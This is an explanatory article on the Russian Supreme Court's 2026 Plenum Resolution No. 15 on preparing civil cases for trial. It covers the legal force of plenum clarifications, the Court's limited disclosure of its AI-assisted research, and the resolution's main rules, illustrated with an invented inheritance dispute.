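# The Russian Supreme Court's Use of AI in Preparing a 2026 Plenum Resolution

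## What is a plenum resolution of the Russian Supreme Court?

In 2026 the Supreme Court of Russia used artificial intelligence (AI), among other tools, while it prepared guidance for lower courts on getting civil cases ready for trial. Vyacheslav Gorshkov, the judge who presented the draft, disclosed that AI served "for the collection and processing of information", according to *And finally… Russian roulette* in Scottish Legal News. The Court's judges debated the draft on 21 April 2026 and adopted a revised text on 21 May, as the Supreme Court (2026) reported in the July issue of its official monthly journal, the Bulletin. The adopted text, Resolution No. 15, "On Preparing Civil Cases for Court Trial", replaces a resolution on the same subject from 24 June 2008.

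A plenum resolution of this kind is a formal act in which the Plenum, the assembly of the Supreme Court's judges, explains to other courts how they should apply a law. Russian lawyers call these explanations *razyasneniya*, or clarifications. Top courts in England and the United States set out the law mainly in judgments on disputes brought to them, but the Plenum can issue a resolution without a dispute, and the resolution doesn't decide a case. It can cover a whole chapter of a code point by point, as Resolution No. 15 did in 68 numbered points.

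### The Court and its Plenum

Two systems of courts sit below the Supreme Court. The courts of general jurisdiction hear most civil, criminal and administrative cases. The arbitrazh courts are state commercial courts, not private arbitrators, and follow their own procedure code. They had their own top court until 2014, and some of its guidance remains in force. The Supreme Court now heads both systems. Under Article 2 of the 2014 law on the Court, it is the supreme judicial body for civil, criminal and administrative cases and for economic disputes (Supreme Court of the Russian Federation, 2014). Resolution No. 15 interprets the Civil Procedure Code, which governs civil cases in the courts of general jurisdiction, so mainly judges in those courts have to work with it.

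The Court supervises lower courts by hearing cases that come up to it. Article 126 of the Constitution and Article 2 of the 2014 law also empower it to give general clarifications on questions of judicial practice, and Article 5 of that law assigns this task to the Plenum. The Plenum first considers "materials acquired through analysis and generalisation of judicial practice" and then gives clarifications, so that courts everywhere apply legislation in the same way. "Generalisation" is a technical term for reading many rulings on one question and working out where the courts agree and where they differ. The law therefore presupposes substantial research before the judges settle any wording, and Gorshkov's remark about AI seems to refer to that stage.

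The Plenum consists of all the Supreme Court's judges, including the Chief Justice (Igor Krasnov since 2025) and the deputies who head the Court's chambers. The law provides for 170 judges in all. The Chief Justice may also invite outsiders to a session, such as the Prosecutor General, the Minister of Justice and judges of other courts. Besides giving clarifications, the Plenum can submit bills to parliament and send requests to the Constitutional Court, a separate body that reviews whether laws comply with the Constitution. The Plenum is distinct from the Presidium, a group of 11 Supreme Court judges that reviews individual cases and approves surveys of case law.

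### From work plan to vote

The Court's rules of procedure govern how a resolution is made. The Plenum approved them in *Об утверждении Регламента Верховного Суда Российской Федерации* (2014) and has amended them since, most recently in March 2026. The Chief Justice has strong influence at the start, since he plans the Plenum's work, draws up the agenda and puts questions before the session for discussion. His deputies organise reviews of case law within their chambers and bring the results to the Plenum. The Plenum also elects a judge as its secretary for three years, who helps plan the work and prepare the drafts.

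The rules set few requirements for consultation. The Plenum must meet at least once every four months, and judges and invited guests receive advance notice of the questions it will consider. People can submit written comments and speak at the session, but the section on the Plenum's procedure does not specify who must have a chance to comment, or for how long. It also does not regulate how the people preparing a draft search for rulings or what tools they use. The section therefore does not prohibit a judge or clerk from using an AI system for that work, or require them to record that they did.

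After the debate, the Plenum can set up an editorial commission to revise the draft in response to comments, so discussion and adoption may fall on different days. For Resolution No. 15, they were a month apart. Adoption requires at least two thirds of the serving judges to attend and a majority of those taking part to vote in favour. With all 170 seats filled, 114 judges would make a quorum, and as few as 58 votes could pass a resolution. The secretary and the drafters then give the adopted text a final editorial check, the Chief Justice and the secretary sign it, and the secretary arranges its publication on the Court's website and in the Bulletin.

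So even a very capable research tool would be several steps removed from the final wording, with the drafters, the debate, usually an editorial commission, and the vote in between. The rules do not determine how closely the judges at each step review the underlying material.

### What force clarifications have

Until September 2026, the law did not fully define the formal status of Plenum resolutions. Article 120 of the Constitution makes judges independent and subject only to the Constitution and federal law, and a Plenum resolution is neither. Article 126 lets the Supreme Court give clarifications but does not require other courts to follow them. On the day it adopted Resolution No. 15, the Plenum also adopted a companion act, Resolution No. 17, sending parliament a bill to amend the law on the Court. The bill's explanatory note is printed in the Supreme Court's *О внесении в Государственную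 Думу Федерального Собрания Российской Федерации проекта федерального конституционного закона* (2026). According to the note, neither the Constitution nor the 2014 law directly described clarifications as "guiding", but nobody questions in the courts' daily work that they are binding.

A ruling that departs from the Plenum's reading of a statute can be overturned on appeal. If a district judge reads an article of the Civil Procedure Code differently from the Plenum, the losing party can cite the resolution in an appeal. The higher court can then set the ruling aside, formally because the judge misinterpreted the statute rather than because the judge disobeyed the Plenum. The Court's note cites provisions in three procedure codes under which this can happen. One of them, Article 392 of the Civil Procedure Code, goes further than an ordinary appeal because it concerns reopening judgments that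 have already taken effect.

A new interpretation by the Supreme Court can affect cases that have already been decided. In July 2026, the Court's Presidium approved a survey of case law in *Об утверждении Обзора судебной практики Верховного Суда Российской Федерации № 2 (2026)* (2026) and provided that courts may review final judgments in factually similar cases if those judgments rest on a different interpretation from the one in point 21 of the survey. People who thought their case was over could therefore find it reopened. This example comes from the Presidium, not the Plenum, and concerns a single point.

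Lower courts do not always adopt the Plenum's explanations quickly. According to the government newspaper Российская газета, in *В России повышают статус разъяснений пленума Верховного суда* (2026), judges often kept deciding cases the old way after the Plenum had explained the law. The correction came only after such cases reached the Supreme Court and it overturned several of them. The weakness of relying on appeals is that a party who does not appeal, or who runs out of money partway through, is left with a decision based on the old interpretation.

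At a meeting of judges on 19 February 2026, President Vladimir Putin proposed that the Supreme Court monitor how courts carry out Plenum resolutions and respond whenever a court ignores one. The legal news agency РАПСИ reported in *Разъяснения Верховного суда РФ станут для судов руководящими* (2026) that he said such resolutions should have the force of a "supreme command", a tsarist-era expression. The Plenum's bill followed in May. Parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета, reported in *Путин подписал закон о руководящем характере разъяснений пленума Верховного суда* (2026) that Putin signed the resulting law on 4 August, and it took effect on 4 September.

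The law inserts the word "guiding" before "clarifications" and allows the Plenum to hear reports from the heads of lower courts on how their courts take account of the Supreme Court's legal positions. As РАПСИ notes, the list of courts begins at the regional level. It excludes district courts and justices of the peace, where ordinary civil cases start, so any pressure on them would have to come through the courts above. Neither amendment creates a penalty for judges who fail to keep up with the Court's positions, although Российская газета wrote that such judges may eventually lose their posts.

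How much this changes is debatable. The law firm Lidings, in *From September 4, 2026, the Law on the Guiding Nature…* (2026), regards the new wording as a formal record of what courts already did. It is more concerned about the reporting by court heads, which would do little harm to judicial independence if limited to statistics but could become a means of administrative control over how judges decide. The firm also points to another Supreme Court bill, No. 1264907-8, which would expressly treat a ruling that disregards the Plenum's positions as a misinterpretation of the law. If parliament passes it, a losing party would have a much clearer ground of appeal.

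### Do clarifications make law?

Russian legal scholars have long disagreed about whether the Plenum's clarifications make law or only explain existing law. Those who say they only explain it cite Article 120 of the Constitution, under which judges answer only to the Constitution and federal law. They conclude that a resolution has no authority of its own and is binding only in so far as it reads the statute correctly. They also point out that the Constitution gives the Court a power to clarify practice, not to legislate. Other scholars argue that a clarification has most of the features of a legal rule, because it is general, it covers an unlimited number of future cases, and a judge who departs from it can expect to see the ruling overturned.

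Under the Civil Procedure Code, a judge may allow extra time for a preliminary hearing, a session held before the trial proper, if the case is "complex". Point 58 of the Supreme Court Plenum's Resolution No. 15, *О подготовке гражданских дел к судебному разбирательству* (2026), lists things a judge may count towards complexity, such as a large number of participants, foreign parties, or homes in remote and hard-to-reach places. This list could be called an interpretation of the word "complex" or a set of criteria that parliament never wrote. It is hard to see what fact would settle the matter, because the two camps mostly agree about what the Plenum does and disagree about what should be called law.

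The 2026 amendment does not settle the dispute either, because Parliament chose the word "guiding" rather than "binding" and Article 120 is unchanged. The distinction already made little practical difference to trial judges, though, because the Plenum instructs courts in point 9 of Resolution No. 15 to follow the legal positions in its resolutions when preparing a case, along with those of the Constitutional Court and the Presidium.

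This is why the way a resolution is prepared matters. A mistake in a clarification affects every case on the same point, while a mistake in an ordinary judgment harms only the parties to one case, who can appeal. The appeal courts would normally catch a mistake, but they work from the same clarification. The mistake may also last for years, as the 2008 resolution on preparing civil cases stayed in force for almost 18 years. Mistakes can also arise before drafting, when people collect the case law. If they miss a line of rulings, the judges may settle a question without learning that some courts had answered it differently, and why.

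### The preparation stage

Resolution No. 15 covers the preparation stage of a civil case, between the court's acceptance of a claim and the trial hearing. During this stage, the judge and the parties establish what the dispute is about, who should take part, which facts matter and who has to prove them, and whether the parties might settle. The stage is compulsory in nearly every civil case, however simple, and normally ends when the judge issues an order scheduling the case for trial.

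At this stage, the judge may hold a preliminary hearing, and must hold one for some questions. The judge generally cannot decide the substance of the dispute at that hearing, but some cases end there, for instance when the claimant has no good excuse for missing the deadline to sue.

### Some terms from AI

A language model is an AI system, trained on very large amounts of text, that can search, summarise and write text on request. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. Gorshkov, as quoted, did not specify what kind of AI the Court used, but language models are the obvious candidate for much legal research today, and most worries about AI in courts are about them.

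A hallucination is a false statement or invented source that a language model presents as real. In September 2026, the newspaper Ведомости reported in *Верховный суд рекомендовал адвокатам проверять документы после использования ИИ* (2026) that the Supreme Court had advised advocates to check documents after using AI. The advice arose from a case in which one side's representative had relied on a court clarification that an AI system had made up.

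Retrieval-augmented generation is meant to reduce such errors. The system fetches documents from a database, such as a collection of court rulings, and the language model uses them to write its answer instead of relying only on what it learned in training. A reader can check the answer against the documents, but the model may still misread a ruling, and the search may miss the relevant one.

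## What did the Court use AI for in 2026, and how do we know?

The Court used AI to collect and process information for the draft. The public evidence shows little more than this. It is essentially half a sentence in the Court's summary of Gorshkov's speech to the Plenum, published in the July 2026 issue of the Bulletin. The summary also lists the people and institutions that worked on the text and the older documents they started from.

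### Who prepared the draft

The Supreme Court's work plan for the first half of 2026 included new guidance on preparing civil cases. The Court's Civil Chamber and its Department for the Systematisation of Legislation and Analysis of Case Law prepared the draft together. The Bulletin does not link the AI to either body, though the department's name suggests it is the most likely place for a research tool. The Bulletin also gives no start date for the work, which may have begun before 2026.

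Gorshkov told the Plenum why the 2008 resolution was no longer enough. Since 2008, the courts of general jurisdiction had acquired a new system of appeals, with separate appellate courts and cassation courts, which review judgments already in force. Parliament had made about 500 changes to the Civil Procedure Code, some of them in the chapter on preparing cases. It had also added chapters on conciliation, simplified proceedings and claims brought for a group of people. The Plenum had meanwhile touched on the preparation stage in several resolutions about other subjects, and Gorshkov said it was time to put the general questions in order. That meant gathering a lot of scattered material, a task software could plausibly help with.

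According to Gorshkov, the drafters developed and updated the 2008 text and took account of two resolutions from 2024, one on preparing cases in the arbitrazh courts and the other on preparing administrative cases. Much of Resolution No. 15 may therefore come from guidance that the Plenum had already adopted, whatever tools the Court used in 2026.

The draft was also meant to record approaches that courts had developed in practice but that no Supreme Court clarification on civil procedure had yet covered. A drafter can take a rule about the judge's duties from the 2008 text but has to search court rulings for an unwritten practice, so research would have mattered most here. If AI affected the substance of the resolution at all, it probably did so in this part, although the Bulletin does not identify any point that came from an AI search.

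A working group also took part, made up of Supreme Court judges, scholars from leading law schools and research institutes, and officials from the Prosecutor General's Office and the Ministry of Justice. The Court then sent the draft to courts of general jurisdiction, academic institutions and the president's State Legal Directorate. The Court's Scientific Advisory Council, a panel of legal experts, discussed the draft at a meeting.

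Gorshkov said that the drafters had studied the comments they received and accepted many of them. The Bulletin does not give the number of comments or their content. Its lists of participants do not include the bar, so it is unclear whether practising advocates took part in the consultation.

### The session of 21 April

Krasnov chaired the session at which Gorshkov presented the draft. Two people spoke in the debate: E. S. Fetisova, a judge of the Moscow Regional Court, and E. S. Ganicheva, a researcher at the government's Institute of Legislation and Comparative Law. The institute's director, Taliya Khabrieva, also attended, as did a deputy prosecutor general, a deputy justice minister, and representatives of the president, the government and both houses of parliament. Some of these guests came from institutions that had helped write the draft. The Bulletin names the two speakers but doesn't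 report what they said, so we can't tell from it whether anybody asked about the AI.

The Plenum adopted a simpler measure the same day, Resolution No. 12, which removed one judge from the presidium of the Arbitrazh Court of Ivanovo Region and set its size at eight. The civil procedure draft took another month. Gorshkov's report mentions refinements to points 9, 18 and 36 during revision, but the Bulletin does not describe the work done between the debate and the vote on 21 May or name the people who did it.

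### What Gorshkov said about AI

The passage on AI is a single sentence. According to its first half, the people working on the draft analysed and generalised case law and scholarly works. The second half is «для сбора и обработки информации использовался в том числе искусственный интеллект». A close translation is "artificial intelligence, among other things, was used to collect and process information".

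"Among other things" implies that AI was one of several means. Gorshkov, as summarised, did not name the others, though ordinary legal databases and staff reading rulings are obvious candidates. The sentence also leaves out who used the AI. It could have been the department that analyses case law, a judge's assistant, or a scholar in the working group using a tool available at their university.

The meaning of "processing" is less clear. On a narrow reading, the AI found and sorted material, and people did the analysis described in the first half of the sentence. On a broader reading, the AI also summarised or compared rulings, and so did part of the generalisation. For example, to study how courts treat a missed deadline at a preliminary hearing, a program could fetch the relevant rulings for staff to read, or it could sort them into groups and write a paragraph on each. Gorshkov's words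 fit both methods, but the second adds the risk that the drafters relied on a wrong description of a ruling that nobody opened.

"Information" is also vague. It most naturally refers to the case law and scholarship mentioned just before it. It might also include comments submitted during the consultation, since language models are commonly used to sort submissions, but nothing else in the summary suggests this.

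The Bulletin's July account was condensed rather than a transcript, so Gorshkov may have said more on 21 April than it printed. The Court was also describing its own work. The Bulletin is therefore a good source for what the Court is prepared to acknowledge, but a weaker one for what the staff did day to day.

### Did AI write a version of the text?

In the foreign press, Scottish Legal News described a larger role for AI than the Bulletin does. It reported that the Court had used AI "to assist in drafting" the resolution and that a "version generated with the help of AI" was circulated for further editing. It attributed this to pro-Kremlin media, without naming an outlet. Its quotation from Gorshkov about collecting and processing information matches the Russian in the Bulletin almost word for word, but the Bulletin does not mention an AI-generated version.

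The Bulletin confirms that the Court used AI while preparing the draft and that the draft was then revised. A reader could hastily conclude from these two facts that AI wrote the draft and people had to correct it. The phrase "AI-assisted draft" makes that conclusion easier to reach, because it can describe a text that AI partly wrote or one whose writers used AI to find rulings.

This explanation is a guess, and the reporters in April may have heard something that the Bulletin left out. But a secondhand account of an unnamed report is not enough to establish that AI produced a version of the guidance, and the official account does not support that claim. We can safely say only that AI helped with the research. The official account does not rule out AI-written passages, since a summary of case law can end up in a draft with few changes.

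The revision is also poor evidence of a problem with AI. As Scottish Legal News reported, the Plenum did not adopt the draft in its original form, but an editorial commission can rework any draft after a debate, including one written without AI.

The accounts also differ in two smaller ways. Gorshkov spoke of the 17 years since the 2008 resolution, while Scottish Legal News wrote of 18. The Plenum adopted the older resolution on 24 June 2008, so on 21 April 2026 it was 17 years and almost ten months old. Gorshkov counted completed years, while rounding up or subtracting 2008 from 2026 gives 18. Scottish Legal News also called the 2008 document a "decree", which might suggest a government order. It was a plenum resolution like its successor, and the Russian word for both, *postanovlenie*, can be translated as "resolution" or "decree".

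### Was it the first time?

Resolution No. 15 may well be the first plenum resolution that the Supreme Court prepared with the help of AI, though neither the Bulletin nor Scottish Legal News says so. Scottish Legal News described the use of AI as "not without precedent", but its example was an apparently AI-written ruling in Krasnodar, not earlier work by the Plenum.

The timing makes it plausible that this was the first such use of AI. In *Правосудие в один клик* (2026), an overview for the legal information service Гарант, Ekaterina Nekrasova wrote that Krasnov announced the courts' move to AI within a month of his appointment as Chief Justice in 2025. The work plan for the first half of 2026 was therefore one of the earliest the Court carried out after the announcement.

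That is still far from proof. Language models were widely available before Krasnov took office, and drafters need not record what software they use. Someone working on one of the 2024 resolutions could have asked a chatbot a question without leaving any trace in the published text. To show that Resolution No. 15 was the first, the Court would have to know how its staff prepared the earlier ones. It would be easier to check the more modest claim that this was the first time the Court acknowledged using AI for a resolution, since that could be compared with reports of past sessions, but Gorshkov's summary does not contain that claim either.

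### What the Court has not disclosed

The text of the resolution does not fill the gaps. Its preamble, which the Court also published in English in the Supreme Court of the Russian Federation's *On Preparing Civil Cases for Court Trial* (2026), gives the legal basis for the clarifications and their purpose, the "correct and uniform application" of the Civil Procedure Code. Resolution No. 15 then goes straight to its first point, without a note on research or method. Gorshkov's summarised remarks leave these matters open:

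- Which system the Court used, and who made it. "Artificial intelligence" could refer to a language model, but also to older software that sorts documents by subject. It could be a commercial product or something built for the courts.
- What data the system worked on. A search limited to published Supreme Court rulings would give a different picture from one that included district courts, where most disputes about the preparation stage begin.
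- What instructions, or prompts, the staff gave it. A request for rulings that support a proposed wording is likely to bring back a more flattering selection than a request for all rulings on the question.
- How much of the work it did. The phrase "among other things" would be true if someone had run a handful of searches, and equally true if the AI had gone through most of the material.
- How people checked the output, and in particular whether anybody opened the rulings that the system found or summarised.

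The consultation was a partial check. A regional court that received the draft could object if a point clashed with its own practice, even without knowing that AI had been involved. But the Bulletin mentions only that the Court sent out the draft, not the research behind it. A reader who has only the draft can spot a bad rule, but would find it much harder to notice that the drafters never saw a group of rulings from another region.

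Comparing the April draft with the adopted text would not answer these questions either, because it would show which words changed between the debate and the vote, but not where the original words came from. Tracing their origin would require the drafters' working papers or a record of their exchanges with the system.

### Later statements

On 29 September, РАПСИ reported that Krasnov had said at a meeting with Azerbaijan's prosecutor general, Kamran Aliyev, that the Supreme Court was using five large language models. He was not speaking about this resolution, and the report does not name the models or describe what they were used for. His remark makes it more likely that Gorshkov had a language model in mind, but it came five months after Gorshkov's speech and described the Court's position in September. Nekrasova's overview mentions four models, but the two figures may not conflict, because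 she was describing a test by Russian courts and Krasnov was describing the Supreme Court's own use.

In remarks that РАПСИ published on 29 October, Denis Kunev, the Supreme Court judge who heads its centre for AI, described a plan to use AI to generalise case law, find repeated errors and group the reasons why higher courts overturn rulings. The results would help the Court identify questions on which judges need clarifications. This kind of research precedes a plenum resolution, but Kunev spoke of it as a future project. If the Court had no regular system for it in October, the drafters in the spring were probably using AI less systematically, perhaps for separate searches or summaries. That would fit the narrow reading of Gorshkov's sentence, although Kunev may only have meant that the Court planned to expand what its staff had already tried.

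Kunev also said that someone has to check that the documents an AI system cites exist, that the system reports their content accurately, and that the documents answer the question asked. He gave these as requirements for the courts' future services, part of the programme under the Concept, the Court's plan for AI. Krasnov approved the Concept on 3 September, three and a half months after the Plenum adopted Resolution No. 15, so the requirements are not evidence that anyone carried out such checks in the spring.

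Most recently, representatives of the Court demonstrated its systems for introducing AI into court proceedings at the AI Journey conference, as РАПСИ reported on 1 December. Under Kunev's plan, the courts' systems are to record every exchange between a user and the AI. Such records would be more useful than the demonstration for the history of Resolution No. 15. If the Court already kept them in the spring of 2026, it could still find out what its drafters asked and what answers they received.

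## What does the new resolution tell judges to do before a civil trial?

In Resolution No. 15, the Plenum tells judges to prepare a civil case before the trial opens. According to the Bulletin, Gorshkov said this preparation speeds cases up and lets courts finish most of them in one hearing. Most of the steps were already in the Civil Procedure Code, and the Plenum mainly explains how to carry them out.

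### What had changed since 2008

Some amendments to the Code after the Plenum adopted the 2008 resolution created new procedures. The table compares five parts of the new resolution with the law in 2008.

| Subject | The law in June 2008 | Resolution No. 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Group claims | The Code had no procedure for them | The judge oversees a public invitation to join the claim (points 38–40 and 62) |
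| Simplified proceedings | The Code had no such procedure | The parties exchange documents by a deadline, with no preliminary hearing (points 13 and 55) |
| Conciliation | Judges encouraged settlements, but courts had no judicial conciliators | The judge must tell the parties about mediators and judicial conciliators (point 14) |
| Web conferences | The Code had no rules on them | Parties can join interviews and preliminary hearings this way (points 22 and 57) |
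| Claims that belong in an arbitrazh court | The court closed the case and the claimant had to file again | The court transfers the case (points 30 and 63) |

The new appeal and cassation courts also affect preparation. An appeal court that hears a case afresh may have to prepare it too, and one of its judges does this alone (points 6 and 16). If a higher court sends a case back for a new trial, the judge who receives it prepares it again, taking into account the earlier work and why the higher court overturned the first decision (point 4).

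Gorshkov said more than 80% of the 2008 document needed updating, the business newspaper Коммерсантъ reported in *Нейросеть зовут в процесс* (2026) on the day of the debate. That figure doesn't mean 80% of the rules changed. For example, the judge's power to add a missing defendant was already in the Code in 2008.

The two resolutions of 2024, on arbitrazh and administrative cases, gave the drafters a more recent model. Resolution No. 15 also borrows from the procedure codes for those cases. Point 45 lets a civil judge request data electronically and cites a provision of the administrative procedure code. Point 66 cites the arbitrazh procedure code for the contents of the order that sets a trial date. Neither code governs civil cases in the courts of general jurisdiction, but Article 1 of the Civil Procedure Code lets a court apply a rule for a similar situation when the Code has none of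 its own. Scholars who think the Plenum makes law could cite point 45 as an example, since it turns a rule for administrative cases into a general instruction for civil ones.

### The judge's tasks

The main exception to compulsory preparation (point 2) is the *sudebny prikaz*, an order that a judge issues from written documents alone, often for an undisputed debt. If a judge later cancels the order and the creditor files an ordinary claim, that claim needs preparation. The Supreme Court's English translation uses "court order" both for the *sudebny prikaz* and, in point 52, for one court's request that another court take evidence.

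Article 148 of the Code sets five tasks for the preparation stage, which the Plenum explains in points 8 to 12:

- The judge works out which facts matter legally, even if neither side has mentioned them.
- The judge identifies the law that applies. If a claimant has relied on the wrong article of the Civil Code, the judge can apply the right one.
- The judge decides who should take part in the case.
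- The parties present their evidence, after the judge has explained who has to prove what.
- The judge tries to reconcile the parties, which the Plenum calls the preferred way to end a civil dispute.

All five are mandatory, and the Plenum warns in point 7 that neglecting one can lead to an unlawful decision or a needless delay.

A judge may begin preparing a case for trial only after opening it. Under point 13, a judge who orders an expert examination or requests documents before then violates the Code, and the resulting evidence has no legal force. After opening the case, the judge issues a written order setting out what each participant must do and by when (point 14). The order must also mention the ways of settling the dispute, but it need not name the articles of law that the judge expects to apply.

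### A contested will

Suppose a man leaves his flat to his two sons, Boris and Viktor. His daughter, Anna, believes he was too ill to understand the will when he signed it and asks a court to declare it invalid. If she wins, the three children will share the flat. She sues only Boris, because he lives there and Viktor moved away years ago.

The family is invented, but in point 29 the Plenum gives a claim against one of several heirs as an example of a case with a missing defendant. Judges normally decide a claim only against the people the claimant sued. They can add a defendant on their own initiative only if the nature of the dispute makes it impossible to decide the case without that person. That applies here, since the court can hardly invalidate the will for Boris alone. The judge therefore adds Viktor, whether or not Anna wants him in the case, gives reasons in an order, and sends him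 a copy of the order with the claim and its attachments.

Now that Viktor has joined the case, the judge has to prepare it again (point 4). If the judge had instead brought in someone with a less direct interest, such as the notary who certified the will, the earlier steps would still count and the judge would only have to fill the gaps. The extra work is worthwhile because a higher court would have to overturn any decision on Viktor's rights made without him, however strong Anna's evidence was (point 10).

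The judge has less power over a claimant who sues entirely the wrong person. If Anna had sued only the notary, the judge could have suggested replacing the notary with the brothers, but could not have insisted (point 30). If she had refused, the judge would have had to prepare and try the claim as she filed it, and she would probably have lost. If a claimant names a wrong defendant just to get into a convenient court, the Plenum requires the judge to send the case to the court where it would have started against the right defendant.

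Under point 18, the judge next checks that the case is in the right court and looks for a bankruptcy case against either side in an arbitrazh court, since that could move the dispute there. The judge also looks for other cases between the same people. If Boris has already sued Anna in the same court over the flat, the judge considers joining the two cases or pausing one of them. If a court has already given a final judgment on the same claim, between the same parties and on the same grounds, Anna's case ends.

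The judge can then invite the parties to an interview, together or separately, in person or by web conference (points 21–23). The interview is less formal than a hearing, though the court keeps an audio or written record. The judge might ask Anna what illness her father had and when she noticed it, and ask the brothers what they dispute. If Viktor does not appear, the judge can still interview the others. An interview is optional, and the judge must consider whether the journey would be difficult or expensive for a party.

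At the interview or later, the judge proposes a settlement (points 24 and 25). Anna and her brothers might agree to sell the flat and divide the money. The judge explains that a court can enforce an approved settlement, that they cannot bring the same dispute again, and that Anna will get back part of her court fee. They can also ask for a judicial conciliator, usually a retired judge, to help them negotiate. To keep the talks fair, the judge must not assess the evidence or predict who will win. This removes an effective way to push people to settle, but it also protects Anna from a judge who has made up their mind before seeing her father's medical records.

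### The evidence

If the talks fail, the judge tells the parties what each of them has to prove (point 41). Anna has to show that her father did not understand what he was signing. The judge sets a deadline for the brothers to submit evidence supporting their objections, which can be no later than the preliminary hearing, or the trial if there is no preliminary hearing. The judge must also warn them that under Article 68 of the Code, if a party who has to prove something holds back evidence, the court can rely on the other side's account.

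Everybody must share their evidence early enough for the others to read it before the hearing. The Plenum does not set a number of days. In November 2026, the Ministry of Justice proposed in *Разработан законопроект…* (2026) that parties disclose evidence seven days before a hearing, while courts could set their own period for large or complex cases. This would make the duty easier to enforce, because judges would no longer have to argue about what counts as enough time. But a fixed period can be too short for someone without a lawyer who receives several hundred pages.

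Anna may need medical records that the hospital will not give her. She can ask the judge to request them, but she must explain why she cannot get them herself, or the judge can refuse (point 43). Even if nobody asks for an expert opinion, the judge can order one after discussing it with the parties (point 49). In this case, psychiatrists would probably study the records and report on the father's state of mind when he signed the will. The judge orders the examination at a preliminary hearing, can pause the case while the experts work, and must resume preparation once the report arrives (point 50).

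Point 45 allows the judge to look up some facts directly. If none of the children submits an extract from the property register, the judge can obtain the data, tell the parties and add it to the file. Besides registers, the Plenum lists postal tracking, the courts' own information systems and the Bank of Russia's Know Your Client platform, which banks use to assess the risk of dealing with a company. The parties can challenge what the judge finds. This is fairly simple with a property register entry, because they can see it and compare it with their own papers. A company would find it harder to challenge a risk rating if it did not know how the Bank of Russia had reached it.

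### The preliminary hearing and the trial date

To order the expert examination at this stage, the judge must hold a preliminary hearing in Anna's case. If the judge adds Viktor to the case at that hearing and he is absent, the judge must adjourn and set another date (point 59).

Boris may object at this stage that Anna sued too late. The judge must then hold a preliminary hearing on the objection (point 54), but can examine only the facts that bear on it, such as when Anna learned of the will (point 56). Anna can ask the court to excuse the delay, for example because she was seriously ill. If the judge finds that she missed the deadline without a good reason, the judge rejects her claim without examining whether her father understood the will (point 60), though she can appeal. Otherwise, the case goes to trial, where the brothers may raise the deadline again. It makes sense to deal with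 this objection before ordering an expensive psychiatric report, although the Plenum does not require this sequence.

The brothers might also decide that Anna is right and admit her claim. The judge cannot accept the admission at the preliminary hearing and has to wait for the trial (point 54), but can approve a settlement or let Anna drop her claim before then. The difference makes some sense, because after an admission the court still has to rule for Anna on the substance of the dispute, and the preparation stage is not meant for that.

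Before setting a trial date, the judge asks whether all the evidence is in and whether anyone has further requests (point 64). If everyone in the case is at the preliminary hearing and both sides agree, the trial can start immediately (point 65). A party who has asked the court to hear the case in their absence counts as agreeing. The notice of the preliminary hearing must therefore warn people that the trial may start the same day (point 57).

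Time spent on a preliminary hearing counts towards the usual two-month limit for a civil case. In complex cases, the judge can set a longer period for the hearing and add it to the limit (point 58). If a judge adds three months, a case that takes five months still counts as on time. This is reasonable when an heir lives abroad, but court statistics will show less delay than the parties experience.

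Parties cannot separately appeal against most orders the judge makes during preparation (point 67). For example, the brothers could not appeal against the preparation order, but they could appeal against an order pausing the case for the expert examination. Without this limit, a party could delay the trial by appealing against one small order after another. But the limit also means that a higher court will not consider some mistakes made during preparation until the trial is over.

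### Prosecutors and group claims

Prosecutors can bring civil claims for other people or for the state. If a prosecutor sues on behalf of a particular person, that person is the claimant and can normally drop the claim (point 36). When the prosecutor sues for the state, a region, a municipality or an indefinite number of people, the prosecutor has the claimant's rights and duties, except the duty to pay court costs. In some cases brought by others, such as adoptions, the prosecutor must also take part in the preparation and give an opinion.

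A prosecutor may find it difficult to drop a claim brought for the state. Under point 36, it is unlawful to drop a claim if doing so affects public interests and constitutional values, and if the judge refuses to accept the withdrawal, preparation for trial continues. Almost any claim for the state affects a public interest, so a literal reading of the rule would leave prosecutors few such claims they could drop, even when the claims turn out to be weak. Judges could avoid that result by asking whether ending the particular case would harm the public, but the Plenum does not give them a test.

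Group claims needed the most explanation because no plenum resolution had covered them before, Коммерсантъ reported. If residents of several buildings sue the same company over the same heating charge, for example, the judge checks that their claims involve a common defendant, similar facts and the same kind of remedy (point 40). The person leading the case must then publish an invitation in the media by a deadline so that others can join. The judge decides where to publish it and can ask the company for the names and addresses of other customers (point 38). If the invitation does not appear in time, the judge sets the claim aside without deciding it, but everyone who joined can still sue separately (point 62).

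### A more active judge

Gorshkov said the resolution gives courts a more active role in preparing cases and, as a result, in deciding them. He also said it encourages judges to stop people from abusing their rights. Under point 20, if Boris files one pointless request after another to delay the trial, the judge can make him pay court costs or can refuse to treat his own expenses as necessary. If he keeps doing it, the judge can order him to compensate Anna for her lost time. At the preliminary hearing, the judge can also raise obvious bad faith that nobody has complained about.

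The case for an active judge is clearest when one side has no lawyer. Anna may not know that she needs medical records or that she should have sued both brothers, and a passive judge would let her lose because of it. But Russian civil procedure is adversarial, meaning the parties are supposed to make their own cases before a neutral judge. If a judge suggests evidence to Anna and then orders an expert report she didn't request, Boris may feel that the judge is acting as her lawyer.

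This worry is partly justified, though the Plenum leaves the basic choices with the parties. The judge cannot replace a defendant against the claimant's wishes or force a person with a separate claim to the flat to join the case (points 30 and 31). The judge must also discuss an expert examination with the parties before ordering one. The power to punish delay is probably riskier, because there is no precise line between a stubborn defence and obstruction, and a judge under pressure to meet the two-month limit has a reason to see obstruction.

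The aim of one hearing applies only to the trial. In the example, Anna might attend an interview and two or three sessions of the preliminary hearing before the trial begins. In simple cases, good preparation could well save everyone a trip to court. In harder cases, it may move the work to an earlier stage without reducing it much, and the judge has to do that work alone. Neither the Bulletin nor Коммерсантъ reports how many cases now end after one hearing, so it will be hard to tell whether the resolution has helped.

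### From the April draft to the adopted text

The adopted text may show some of the refinements to points 9, 18 and 36 that Gorshkov mentioned. Points 9 and 36 each include a sentence that begins «Обратить внимание» ("to draw attention"), an infinitive that does not fit the surrounding grammar and opens no other sentence in the resolution. The sentence in point 9 reminds judges that they can sometimes go beyond what the claimant asked for, for example to protect public interests. The one in point 36 restricts prosecutors who want to drop claims. Somebody may have added both late in the drafting, perhaps at the request of the same institution, but this is a guess. The Plenum often used the same phrase in older resolutions, and point 18 has no such sentence.

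A change on AI is much better documented. Коммерсантъ reported that Fetisova, the Moscow Regional Court judge who spoke in the debate, pointed out that the draft did not deal with evidence created with AI, although such evidence was no longer rare in court. She proposed requiring people to tell the court about it. Point 42 of the adopted text requires people who submit "information about facts obtained using artificial intelligence technologies" to inform the court.

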